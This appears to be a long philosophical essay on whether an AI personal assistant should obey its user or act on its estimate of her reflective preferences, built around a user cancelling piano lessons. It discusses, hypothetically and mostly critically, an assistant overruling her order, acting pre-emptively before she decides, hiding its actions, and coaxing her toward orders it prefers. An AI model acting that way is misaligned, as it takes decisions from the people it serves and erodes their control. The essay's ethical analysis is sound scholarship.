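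Other replies preserve part of the approach. Researchers can represent incomplete preferences with ranges of values or partial rankings. For narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single reward may be good enough. Their objections apply mainly to an assistant that helps someone in all areas of her life for years.

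Over such a period, preferences change. Some changes result from learning, as when Mara discovers that she likes playing duets, and an assistant can treat these as revealing what she already wanted. But if she takes up pottery and stops caring about music, neither the earlier Mara nor the later one is better informed. An assistant that serves whatever she wants at the moment may also succeed by changing what she wants. Russell lists as an open problem how to ensure that machines have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

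Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which people would have to agree on. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know someone's preferences, and helps her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. This sounds close to obedience, except that they also say a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. To decide whether to cancel the lessons, their assistant would therefore have to judge whether Mara is making a hard choice or a mistake about her own values.

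A looser form of the evidence view can withstand this critique. An instruction can be evidence of someone's values, or of what would help her, even if she has no fixed utility function. But the formal results then no longer apply directly, because the theorems on when deference is beneficial assume a human with a definite θ and a robot trying to estimate it.

### From actual to idealized preferences

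The calculation about Mara was already about what she would want on reflection. In the basic assistance game, by contrast, the human knows θ and acts on it, perhaps with some noise. If θ stands for Mara's idealized preferences, she doesn't know it either, and the assistant needs a theory of how those preferences differ from the ones she acts on.

The first assistant assumed that Mara would say "cancel" with probability 0.9 if she would cancel on reflection, and with probability 0.2 if she wouldn't. Suppose a second assistant has the same prior of 0.8 that she would keep the lessons, but assumes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 instead. Both assistants expect her to say "cancel" on 34% of such evenings, so counting how often she says it can't show which assistant is right. But when she does say it, the first assistant puts the probability that she would cancel on reflection at 0.53 and sends the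 message, while the second puts it at 0.29 and keeps the lessons.

To choose between them, someone would have to observe what people like Mara want after they have reflected, which is sometimes possible. Mara said twice that she was glad she hadn't quit, and that is evidence about her bad evenings. But it is weaker than it looks, because she might also have been glad if she had quit.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a more ambitious idealization, a target that depends on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. No one has ever been in this condition, so past behaviour cannot show how well an assistant estimates what people would want in it. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky acknowledges that volition cannot be observed directly and warns that extrapolations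 can be unpredictable or contradict themselves. If Mara would complain with or without the lessons, he would call her volition muddled. When such problems become too severe, he wants the machine to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

The founding results also become less reassuring. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot could learn from mistaken orders because the mistakes were random and averaged out. But the gap between what Mara wants and what she would want on reflection might be the same every time. If she always underrates how much she would enjoy performing, seeing more of her orders won't correct the error. The assistant will either mistake it for her preference or, if it assumed from the start that she is biased, discount whatever she says about performing.

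Deference loses value in the same way. It was valuable in the off-switch game because the human could tell good actions from bad ones. If the standard is what an improved Mara would choose, the real Mara is by definition a less reliable judge of it, so the assistant learns less from her objections.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution that works where people are still learning what they want. A defender of the evidence view could accept that limit and allow only short-distance idealizations, the kind Mara would readily agree with once the assistant explained them. Yudkowsky recommended this between friends because people are bad at predicting each other. An assistant would have reason to do the same even if it predicted Mara's behaviour better, because her agreement is often the only available check on its estimate of what she wants. So if it has reminded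 her about the wedding and the last two times, and she still says "cancel", it should cancel.

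## Counting the wish to be obeyed as one more preference

Most people want their lives to go well, and they also want to run those lives themselves. Mara may want to keep the piano, but she also wants to decide whether it stays. An assistant that leaves out this second wish has a poor model of her preferences. If it includes the wish, it has a reason to obey her even when it thinks her order is a mistake. It can still treat the order as evidence, so this compromise may keep the evidence view's method while producing most of the obedience required under the command view.

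### What being obeyed is worth

Suppose the right decision about the lessons is worth s more to Mara than the wrong one. Having the assistant follow her order is worth w to her, whether or not the order is wise. After hearing the order, the assistant puts the probability that she would keep the lessons on reflection at q. Keeping them is then worth qs on average, and cancelling them is worth (1 − q)s + w. The assistant should obey when

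w > s(2q − 1).

In the Bayesian model, the assistant that began 90% sure she would keep the lessons ended with q = 2/3 and overruled her. If w is 0.5 and s is 1, the right-hand side is about 0.33 and the assistant cancels. If s is 2, the right-hand side is about 0.67 and the assistant keeps the lessons. The assistant's decision changes at s = 1.5.

This protects some of Mara's decisions permanently. Even if the assistant is certain that she is wrong, it obeys as long as w is greater than s, that is, when the mistake would harm her less than being overruled would. That partly answers the worry that an assistant will defer less and less as it learns about her. But if w is fixed, this protects only small decisions, such as what she eats for lunch, and the assistant may still overrule her on large ones, such as her career.

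A defender of the compromise can say that w should rise with the stakes, since most people would mind being overruled about whom to marry far more than about lunch. Suppose w is always some multiple k of s. The assistant then obeys when k > 2q − 1, whatever the stakes. If k is 0.5, it obeys until q reaches 0.75, so Mara keeps her large decisions only while the assistant is unsure about them. To keep every decision, however sure the assistant is, she needs a k above 1, which means she would rather make the wrong choice herself than have the assistant make the right one for her. Many people feel that way about marriage, but few do about their tax returns.

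What w measures also matters. If it measured only Mara's annoyance, the assistant could avoid annoying her by hiding what it had done. The compromise is attractive only if w mostly measures the value of shaping her own life, which she loses even if she never finds out what the assistant did.

Even then, the assistant may find ways around Mara's wish to be obeyed. If it gains w whenever it carries out an order, it has a reason to coax her into giving orders it already agrees with. If it instead loses w whenever it overrules her, it has a reason to act before she says anything. On Monday, it could renew the lessons for a year, before the bad lesson on Wednesday, much as Sabina paid Ernest's debt before he had a view about it. A designer would have to count pre-empting Mara's decisions as a loss too.

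### A good and a right

Groll would accept w as part of the calculation. In a note, he disagrees with Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who treat self-determination as a value separate from well-being. He thinks that once we regard self-determination as a value, it makes most sense to count it as part of a person's well-being. But Bob's right to decide gave his doctor a reason that didn't depend on Bob's good. Making w larger gives more weight to Mara's good without adding her right to decide.

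The difference is clearest when someone cares little about deciding for himself. Suppose Mara's brother is happy to let other people arrange his evenings, so his w is close to zero, and he tells his assistant to cancel his judo class. Under the compromise, his order has little force beyond what it reveals about his other preferences, so his assistant may overrule him at much lower stakes than Mara's assistant would need to overrule her. Yet he has as much right as Mara to decide how to spend his evenings, and people don't normally have to prove that they value their independence before others must accept their refusal.

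The defender can reply that overruling a user who really doesn't mind does him little harm. That may be true, but the reply makes the user's right to decide depend on how much he enjoys having it. He can give the decision away by telling the assistant to do whatever it thinks best, but he hasn't done that just by being easygoing.

### A large weight or a standing rule

If the designer sets w higher than anything that could be at stake in Mara's ordinary affairs, the assistant will obey her in all of them. Because w is finite, a catastrophe will still outweigh it. This handles the case of Tom, the young man who would die over a disappointment, more easily than an exclusion does. A defender of the compromise can fairly ask what it lacks.

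One problem is that w was supposed to be an estimate of what Mara wants. If the evidence suggests that she would trade a little independence for a large gain, a designer who sets w to an enormous number anyway is adopting a rule of obedience and labeling it a preference. He may have good reasons for the rule, but he has to justify it on grounds other than her preferences.

One source is Raz's theory of authority, the service conception. In this theory, the test of a command is whether obeying it helps someone act on reasons he already has. For example, a tourist crossing a glacier does better by following his guide. Once he has accepted her guidance, he shouldn't reconsider each of her orders on its merits, because he would then be relying again on his own judgment, which hers was meant to replace.

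In Mara's case, the assistant is the one taking orders, and its reasons concern her good, which she usually knows more about than it does. It may therefore serve her better by always obeying than by trying to pick out her mistakes. Suppose that over a year it is inclined to overrule 100 of her orders, each with q = 2/3 and s = 1, and that w is 0.2. If its probabilities are accurate and it overrules all 100, she gains about 33 and loses 20. If it is overconfident and is right only half the time, she gains nothing and still loses 20. The assistant may be unable to tell whether it is overconfident, since it would have to check its judgment against the same records that produced it. A rule of obedience also lets Mara tell it to cancel something and stop thinking about it, a benefit that doesn't show up in any single decision.

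John Rawls's "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) explains how such a rule could bind the assistant even when breaking it would do some good. Rawls separates justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood baseball. He can argue for changing the rules, but not during his turn at bat. Promising is similar, since promises would be of little use if people reconsidered, when the time came to keep them, whether doing so was for the best. On this model, designers decide whether obedience serves users, and the assistant follows Mara's instructions without reopening that question.

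Groll can accept this, since he leaves open whether the practice of obeying people's demands has to be justified by the good it does. Such a rule is probably the best version of the compromise. Under it, the assistant treats Mara's will as structurally decisive, and evidence about what people want matters only when someone chooses the rule.

But the rule lasts only as long as it serves people, so Mara would still lose her authority over a perceptive enough assistant. Raz's test might even give the assistant authority over her. If it knows better than she does what is good for her, she would comply better with her own reasons by obeying it. As Groll summarizes Darwall's objection, Raz's conception seems to create authority where there is none.

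Raz later added a condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. That probably keeps the assistant from acquiring authority over Mara's piano lessons. But the condition works by comparing the importance of deciding with the importance of being right, which is the comparison between w and s again. Groll thinks Raz and Darwall really disagree about whether authority can ultimately be explained in terms of anything else. Someone who sides with Darwall will think the rule treats Mara correctly, but for the wrong reason.

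### The last word and deep commitments

So far, we have treated the wish to run one's own life as a single quantity. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two concerns within it, sovereignty (having the final say over a matter) and non-alienation (living by one's own deep commitments).

Enoch imagines that his daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. He appreciates her concern, but explains that it is his body and his life, and asks again. If she still refuses, she offends against his sovereignty but doesn't alienate him from anything, since none of his deep commitments depends on how salty his dinner is.

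The two can also conflict. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch notes that paternalism towards a weak-willed person may bring her life closer to her deep commitments and still offend against her sovereignty. An assistant that keeps Mara's lessons may do the same if its estimate is right and music is one of her deep commitments.

This matters for hypothetical consent, which is what someone would have agreed to in conditions that don't hold, such as being awake or better informed. Critics say it is not consent at all. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances. Enoch replies that whether a hypothetical substitute is good enough depends on why the actual thing mattered.

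Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion and would both refuse it if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose refusal would express her religion. The other is afraid of needles, and may regard his fear as something to overcome. He thinks the doctor may treat the anxious patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because it violates something central to who she is. Since neither patient can decide anything at the moment, the difference concerns non-alienation, for which what someone would have said can matter a great deal if it reflects commitments she identifies with.

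Hypothetical consent can't do the same for sovereignty. If the salt is Enoch's to decide about and he has decided, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently in other conditions. The same is true of idealized preferences, which are also about what someone would choose in other conditions. If the assistant keeps Mara's lessons, her idealized preferences can support the claim that it served her commitments, but not that it respected her decision.

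Enoch allows for some gentle idealization even here. Someone who corrects an apparent slip in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty. But if she is there insisting that it isn't a mistake, he can no longer claim to be respecting her sovereignty, although he might still claim to be loyal to her deeper commitments.

None of this rules out the compromise. Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters in itself or only because having the final say usually helps people live by their commitments. On the second view, sovereignty is a rule of thumb that evidence about Mara's commitments could override. The salt case counts against this second view, because the complaint in it seems fair even though no commitment is at stake. A defender could answer that a general practice of respecting such complaints protects people's commitments overall. Enoch himself suggests that consent might get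 its power from the value of autonomy and still keep some of that power where autonomy is not at stake.

### What an idealized Mara would say about being overruled

An idealized Mara might keep the lessons herself and still not want the assistant to keep them after the actual Mara has told it to cancel. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. To handle such cases, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want done to the actual person, imperfect as she is. He thinks the adviser would very plausibly not want anyone to override the person's actual refusal of sex. He is much less sure about other intrusions on the body, and piano lessons are even further from the case of sex, where his intuition is firm.

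Suppose the idealized Mara would refuse to let the assistant overrule her. An assistant that serves her idealized preferences should then cancel the lessons, as the command view requires. But its reason is another estimate, of how much a better informed Mara would mind being overruled. It might not obey the same instruction from a user whose idealized self would mind less.

Idealizing Mara also removes one of her reasons for wanting to decide. People want to make their own choices partly because they expect to choose better than others would. An idealized Mara who knows the piano is right for her has no such reason to leave the choice to the actual Mara. She would object to overruling the actual Mara only if she valued the actual Mara's deciding for its own sake.

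The actual Mara might try to settle the matter by saying, "Never overrule me about the piano." Under the compromise, the assistant treats this as evidence of how much she minds being overruled and raises its estimate of w, perhaps by a lot. But high enough stakes could outweigh w, so the assistant would still decide whether to obey her.

Suppose the idealized Mara would endorse being overruled. Her endorsement would help show that keeping the lessons wouldn't alienate her from her commitments. But on Enoch's account, it wouldn't make overruling her any more respectful of her sovereignty, because it is hypothetical, like the preference.

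The assistant could instead ask for her actual endorsement. On a calm Sunday, it could point out that she tends to talk of quitting after bad lessons, and offer to wait a week before cancelling when that happens. If she agrees, it can delay the next cancellation because she told it to. It should also ask whether she wants to be able to call off the arrangement on the evening of a bad lesson, since otherwise it may have to choose between two of her instructions.

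### Predicting what a patient would choose

Medicine has a well-developed debate about whether evidence can replace a decision. When patients lose the capacity to decide and have left no usable instructions, a relative or other surrogate usually decides for them. In many places, the standard is substituted judgment, which means the surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

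Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) report in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that when it is unclear which treatment is clinically indicated, surrogates predict what the patient would want only slightly better than chance. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical tool called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Large surveys would record people's demographic details, health, values and relevant experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. A model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these respondents and estimate what she would most likely choose.

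Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind could fail to respect her autonomy. If a hospital stops someone's tube feeding because most people of her age and background would refuse it, it hasn't based the decision on her own values. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized version, a language model adapted to one person using her emails, health records, past treatment decisions or answers to questionnaires. It could detect a preference that her demographic group doesn't share.

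Some critics think this still isn't enough, because a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require this of people. If a daughter correctly reports what her father said he wanted, but doesn't know why he wanted it, few would say that following her report fails to respect him.

Another objection, from the philosopher Mainz, is that people also have preferences about how others predict their preferences. Someone might hate the idea of a model reading her old social media posts, however accurate its predictions were. Earp and colleagues answer that people should choose in advance, where possible, whether to have a predictor and what data it may use. They point out that using or declining one would then be an act of self-determination. This is a good answer, but it relies on the patient's actual decision, not on the quality of the prediction.

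There is little evidence so far on how accurate personalized predictors are. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers of an early prototype that uses somewhat different machine-learning methods. They report a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which they describe as on par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. The prototype could help a relative who would otherwise be guessing, but it is still wrong about three times in ten. The paper also cites a model personalized with interviews that predicted a wide range of attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Earp and colleagues expect such abilities to carry over to medicine, but agree that only testing can show whether they do.

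Even the accuracy figures may be unreliable, because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction is right. Even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers can ask competent people about hypothetical scenarios and compare their answers with the predictions, but people may choose differently when the situation is real.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity, a distinction close to Enoch's. Its discussion suggests that prediction is futile for physicians who understand autonomy as sovereignty, because it doesn't help the patient form or express a decision. But on that view a surrogate's judgment is equally futile. Physicians who understand autonomy as authenticity, meaning that decisions cohere with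 the patient's preferences, have more reason to welcome a better prediction.

Surrogates may care about having the final say. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of using predictors. However, a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made.

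Mara's case differs because she can decide and has decided. A hospital's predictor can be worth using even if it is only modestly accurate, because the alternative is a relative's guess. The alternative to the assistant's estimate is Mara's own decision. Earp and colleagues intend their predictor for cases where there isn't enough advance information to determine the patient's preferences directly. A clear directive that covers the situation would make the predictor unnecessary, and Mara's instruction is both clear and current.

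The predictor also has a more modest target than idealized preferences, because it estimates what the patient would choose if she had capacity, not if she were wiser. The nearest parallel in Mara's case is the teacher's offer that arrived while she was on the plane.

When Mara can be reached, a prediction can still help her decide. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive while the person can still approve or edit it. Mara's assistant could likewise draft a message asking the teacher for a month's break, show it to Mara beside the cancellation, and send whichever she picks.

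## Whether doing what was asked can still disrespect the person

Suppose Mara's assistant sends the cancellation after all. It was 80% sure that she would keep the piano lessons on reflection. Her order lowered that to 47%, so it concluded that cancelling was best for her. If it had started at 83%, it would have kept the lessons despite her order. Mara gets what she asked for and never learns how close the assistant came to disobeying her.

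Groll thinks Bob's doctor disrespected him when she followed his wishes on the strength of her own judgment about his good. His argument, carried over to Mara, has four premises:

1. Whether Mara keeps taking piano lessons is her decision.
2. To respect someone's right to make a decision, others must treat what she decides as settling the matter. It isn't enough that they reach the same result.
3. The assistant did not treat Mara's decision as settling the matter.
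4. When an assistant fails to do this, it disrespects the user.

If all four are true, the assistant disrespected Mara's will even though it did what she wanted because she wanted it.

It is hard to deny that the lessons are hers to decide about. The assistant also didn't let her decision settle the matter, since a few more fond remarks about the piano in her emails would have outweighed it. An assistant that followed a standing rule of obedience would have let her decision settle it, even if its designers had adopted the rule only because obedience usually serves people well. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every assistant whose designers care about preferences. The premises about what respect requires and whether a program can fail to show it are more disputable.

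### Power that goes unused

Mara's Wednesdays are free whichever way the assistant reasoned. A defender of the argument can say she has still lost something, since she got her way only because the assistant happened to agree with her.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old republican idea that explains why this might matter. He holds that people are unfree when they are subject to someone else's discretion, even if that person never uses it against them. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because his master lets him.

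Mara's position is far milder, since she can phone the teacher herself or get a different assistant. The assistant also may not have discretion in Pettit's sense. In *Republicanism* (1997), he objected to power whose holder isn't forced to track the interests and opinions of the people under it. An assistant that reliably tracked what Mara would want on reflection might pass that test. In later work, he asked whether people control the power that others have over them. The assistant does worse on this test, because Mara's orders influence its decision but don't control it.

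The usual reply is that unused power harms nobody. If the assistant would overrule Mara once in a thousand orders, the other 999 seem unaffected. A republican can agree that she is unharmed, because his complaint is about her standing. He can add that people behave differently once they know about this kind of power. If Mara knew that praising the piano would count against her next order, she might stop praising it. But in this case she doesn't know, so those effects can't explain what is wrong.

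Knowledge may be a better comparison. Enoch argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that even the best nudges, which steer people without forcing them, are in tension with autonomy, and he compares autonomy to knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time. Similarly, Mara's life might match her decision without being under her control. The comparison is imperfect because her order helped bring about the result, whereas a stopped clock doesn't respond to the time.

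However, the possibility that she might not have got her way can't be the whole explanation. If her calendar software had a bug that blocked one cancellation in three, it would leave her with less control than the assistant does, but nobody would call the bug disrespectful. Almost any good friend would also stop her in some circumstances, such as if she were about to do what Tom planned, and this doesn't mean the friend has power over her piano lessons.

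The reason Mara might not have got her way must matter too. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, describes paternalists as trying to break the usual causal link between a person's judgment and her actions by inserting their own judgment. The assistant inserted its judgment in this way, which the bug couldn't do because it has no judgment. But Cholbi is writing about people who go on to intervene. He says that paternalists compare what the other person would do with and without their intervention, and conclude that she would act better with it. Mara's assistant made the same comparison and concluded, by a narrow margin, that stepping in wouldn't help.

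### Beliefs, motives and messages

Mara might complain that the assistant thinks too little of her judgment. Many philosophers think paternalism is insulting because it involves this low opinion of someone's judgment, and Shiffrin's paternalist also thinks his own judgment is better.

Enoch objects that such a belief may be true and well supported. The assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that Mara will say "cancel" on an evening like this even if she would keep the lessons on reflection. If that figure is accurate, it would be odd to ask the assistant to believe something else. Begon reports a related doubt. Everyone reasons badly some of the time, so distrusting someone's reasoning needn't insult her. One could still insist that a belief about someone's competence needs more evidence than a belief about the weather, because more is at stake for her. But Enoch considers ways that something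 besides evidence could determine what it is reasonable to believe, and argues that they fail.

Enoch thinks the wrong lies in how people act on their doubts about someone's judgment. Van Oosterum explains this with Quong's case of a friend who wants to borrow money, probably for drugs. You may be right about the friend, but he can still ask why his spending is your business. If you ignore that question and refuse for his own good, Enoch thinks you deny the value of his autonomy. An assistant could respect Mara's autonomy by using its doubts about her judgment to decide what to tell her, but not whether to obey her.

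The implications are less clear for an assistant that weighed Mara's order and then carried it out. Its doubts about her counted against cancelling, but it cancelled anyway, so it didn't act on its distrust. It did act for her good, but that can't be enough to make what it did wrong. A friend who phones the teacher because Mara asked him to does nothing wrong if he is also pleased because he thinks she'll be better off. Exclusionary reasons are most plausible when they bar people from acting against someone's decision for her own good, and neither the friend nor the assistant did that.

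The friend would have phoned whatever he thought about the piano, but the assistant treated the decision whether to cancel as its own. Shiffrin's idea that a paternalist substitutes his judgment for another person's describes this better than distrust does, as long as substitution can include taking over a decision and making it the same way. If the assistant wronged Mara, it did so by taking over her decision, which it could have done while thinking highly of her.

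Even so, the wrong would be small. Cholbi argues that some paternalistic acts intrude on a person's agency more than others. A friend who wants to make you more frugal might insist that you don't buy her birthday presents. She would intrude more if she disabled the pop-up advertisements on your computer that feed your compulsive spending. An assistant that weighs Mara's order and then carries it out intrudes less than one that keeps her lessons without telling her.

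An act may also be wrong because of the message it sends. Barclay says philosophers increasingly treat paternalism as a failure of respect, either in how the paternalist regards someone or in what others can reasonably take his conduct to express. She quotes Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that governments that impose social insurance for paternalistic reasons in effect tell citizens they are "too stupid to run their lives".

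But what an act expresses depends heavily on the circumstances. Barclay argues that leaving a decision to someone with a severe cognitive disability can sometimes suggest that she matters less than other people. An assistant that cancelled years of lessons without mentioning the wedding might also seem not to care about Mara. So someone concerned only with what acts express has no general reason to prefer obedience.

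A message also needs a recipient. Bob protested because his doctor told him that she had decided. Mara hears nothing insulting if her assistant only reports that the lessons are off. Cholbi thinks paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, although he reads Cornell as putting the insult first. Cholbi's order seems right in this case, because if Mara later read a log of the assistant's reasoning, she would object to what the assistant had already done.

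A judgment may seem more insulting the more personal it is. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that a state doesn't deny or diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about her abilities. It adds that laws have the advantage of being general, which makes them less likely to stigmatize anyone. By that reasoning, a developer who added a one-day delay to every user's cancellations would insult Mara less than an assistant that delayed only hers after reading two years of her mail. But the general delay would also hold up many people who didn't need it.

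### Whether a program can show disrespect

If disrespect is an attitude, the argument might fail because Mara's assistant, unlike Bob's doctor, may have no attitudes towards the person it helps.

Some researchers avoid this problem by looking at how people experience the system. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) argue that how users feel treated matters morally, whether or not a system can intend offence. They point out that people apply social expectations to quite simple machines, and cite earlier work in which people described self-checkout machines as rude for shaming them in public, even though they knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to offend. Their own example of a covert insult is an app that congratulates someone on taking no steps that day.

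This is good evidence that a program can hurt people's feelings, and that designers should care. But Mara doesn't know how her assistant reached its decision, so she feels nothing about it. And she might feel patronized by a single reminder about the wedding, even though almost everyone would consider the reminder permissible. Her feelings are therefore not a reliable sign of whether the assistant left the decision to her.

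Behaviour can also be disrespectful regardless of what anyone feels. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who guides a visually impaired person without asking. This may be considerate, but it is disrespectful because it diminishes the person's agency. The paper also describes "directive respect", changing one's behaviour to recognize the authority of a law, a rule or a stated preference. An assistant that cancels because Mara said so shows something like this, at least if a program can recognize authority by letting her instruction control what it does.

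However, their survey also includes Robin Dillon's "care respect", which involves responding to people's needs and promoting their well-being. An assistant that weighs what is good for Mara may show more care respect than one that simply obeys. Both are recognizable kinds of respect, so someone who thinks Mara's order should settle the matter has to explain why directive respect takes priority here. The obvious explanation is that the decision is hers, which was the argument's first premise.

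Another suggestion is that the disrespect comes from the designers. Seymour and colleagues cite Langdon Winner's account of how the planner Robert Moses kept people without cars out of parts of the city by building bridges too low for buses. A bridge has no attitudes, but it can embody the decisions of people who do. Similarly, a company that deliberately builds assistants to weigh their users' orders has decided that users won't have the final say.

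The designers may not have intended any paternalism, though. Training can produce habits that nobody chose, and an assistant might learn to second-guess people because it was rewarded for happy outcomes. Cholbi compares paternalism with cruelty. We understand cruelty by thinking of someone who knowingly causes pain, but people can also be cruel by accident or through ignorance. This may explain how a well-meaning company could be paternalistic without realizing it, but it doesn't show that a program with no psychology could be.

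Or the company's motives may be worse than paternalistic. Suppose it earns a commission on Mara's lessons and has its assistants discourage people from cancelling. Groll wouldn't call this paternalism, just as he wouldn't call Eleanor paternalistic if she had banned trans fats to save money. Mara still has a strong complaint, because the company is making money from her through an assistant that is supposed to work for her.

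The most promising way to defend the argument is to say that a decision procedure can itself be disrespectful. Imagine a hospital that sends every competent patient's refusal of treatment to a panel, which decides whether refusing is in the patient's interest. The panel's members admire their patients and have approved every refusal so far. A patient could still object that her refusal doesn't need the panel's approval. She is objecting to the procedure, and her objection would still apply if the hospital replaced the panel with a program that gave the same answers.

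This fits Groll's account well, since he asks what place someone's will has in the decision. We can also test it without knowing whether the assistant has attitudes, by keeping Mara's order the same, changing only the evidence about what is good for her, and seeing whether the assistant still cancels.

But a procedure can't apologize or be ashamed. If Mara wants someone to answer for it, she has to go to the company, as the patient would go to the hospital. So it may be more accurate to say that the company disrespects her by giving her this assistant than that the assistant does. A sceptic who reserves "disrespect" for beings with attitudes could accept that. He could also accept that the assistant didn't give Mara the authority she should have had over her lessons, which is most of what the argument was meant to show.

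### Zella's defence

Zella weighed her employees' petition, agreed with it and banned trans fats, and Groll saw nothing wrong with that. Mara's assistant could try the same defence. On the sound judgment account, the assistant goes wrong only if it withholds authority from her partly because it expects her to judge badly, and it thought she was probably right. Estimating her idealized preferences doesn't commit it to a low opinion of her, but it wouldn't need a separate estimate if it thought her orders always matched those preferences. Groll's account also covers people who think their judgment is needed as a "check or possible corrective", which is how the assistant uses its estimate. Zella wasn't checking her employees' judgment in this way.

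An assistant could avoid the charge of disrespect if it had some unrelated reason for not treating Mara's instruction as authoritative, but it is hard to think of one that would also lead it to consider what is good for her. Even then, it would have only half of Zella's defence, because Zella's employees had no clear right to set the menu, while Mara has the right to cancel the lessons.

### When Mara is later glad

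Now suppose the assistant keeps the lessons against Mara's order. In June she plays at her sister's wedding, and afterwards she says she is glad the assistant didn't listen to her.

This suggests that the assistant's estimate was right, but not that the assistant was entitled to act on it. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and has the brakes repaired, you may be delighted and still tell him never to do it again. You may also forgive him, which makes sense only if he did something wrong. Mara could be glad that she kept playing and still object to how it happened.

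People react this way even when far more is at stake. After an explosion in Texas in 1973 left Dax Cowart with severe burns, doctors treated him for months despite his repeated refusals. He later became a lawyer and was glad to be alive, but he still maintained that the doctors should have respected his refusal. One could disagree with him, but being glad of the outcome didn't commit him to approving of what the doctors did.

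Approval afterwards does sometimes change things. In the law of agency, a principal can ratify an act that her agent had no authority to perform, and the law then generally treats it as authorized. Mara might do something similar by telling the assistant it was right to ignore her, but until June it was still disobeying her. A principal is also free not to ratify, so an agent who acts in the hope that she will is taking a risk with authority that isn't his.

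The intervention may also have caused her approval. If six more months at the piano led her to value playing, her gladness isn't evidence that she valued it before. In *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, Davies argues that the prospect of a change in someone's values may sometimes justify paternalism, even when nobody can predict the change, if the risk and the harm are both significant. Quitting the piano would almost certainly not meet that condition.

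A stronger defence of the assistant appeals to what Mara valued all along. *Internal and External Paternalism* discusses Mr. R., who is paralysed from the neck down after an accident and will permanently need a ventilator. A few days after the accident, having heard his prognosis, he asks to have the ventilator disconnected. He is competent to decide, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that the trauma has distorted who he is and that the hospital should refuse.

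The paper contrasts Mr. R. with a Jehovah's Witness whose doctor gives him blood during an operation because society considers his religious beliefs mistaken. That doctor applies an outside standard, whereas the intern judges Mr. R. by Mr. R.'s own values. These may be the values of his "true self", meaning his deepest and most stable commitments, or of his "ideal self", meaning what he would value if he were more imaginative or coherent. Evidence about a true self usually comes from the past, while evidence about an ideal self usually concerns what the person will come to think. Mara's assistant has some of each, since it has her old remarks about the piano and expects her to feel differently by Friday.

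The paper argues that paternalism like the intern's is easier to justify because it protects what the person himself really values. But it is still paternalism, since it goes against his current judgment for his own good. The same is true of keeping Mara's lessons, even if the assistant is completely right about her ideal self.

The paper considers the natural objection that Mr. R. might resent having his ideal self's values imposed on him as much as he would a stranger's. It replies that it matters whether he could come to recognize that self's authority by deliberating, rather than through a non-rational conversion or being hit on the head with a hammer. If he could, the intern is respecting his authority over his own values, although he hasn't yet exercised it. Once he recognizes his ideal self's authority, he consents, and paternalism is no longer at issue.

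On this account, Mara's gladness in June is some evidence that she could have reached the same view by reflecting in January, and so that the assistant's paternalism was of the more defensible kind. But giving her its reasons and seeing whether she agreed was a better way to find out. In the version of the story where the assistant reminded her about the wedding and she still said "cancel", she deliberated and disagreed. If the assistant may reply that she could have agreed with more time or imagination, it can say the same after every refusal.

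The defence is also weaker for Mara than for Mr. R. because her decision is easier to reverse. If the hospital disconnects his ventilator, he can never change his mind, which is a strong reason to wait even if the decision is his. If Mara regrets quitting, she can ask for her lessons back, though she may have to join a waiting list.

Her gratitude may even make it harder for her to quit next time. An assistant that treats everything she says as evidence of her preferences will become more confident that she wants to keep playing, so it will be less likely to obey a later order to cancel.

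## What developers' rules say and how assistants behave

Mara's assistant is invented, but companies that build real assistants have to decide how those assistants should treat instructions. Two of the largest have published long documents on the subject. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for its model Claude.

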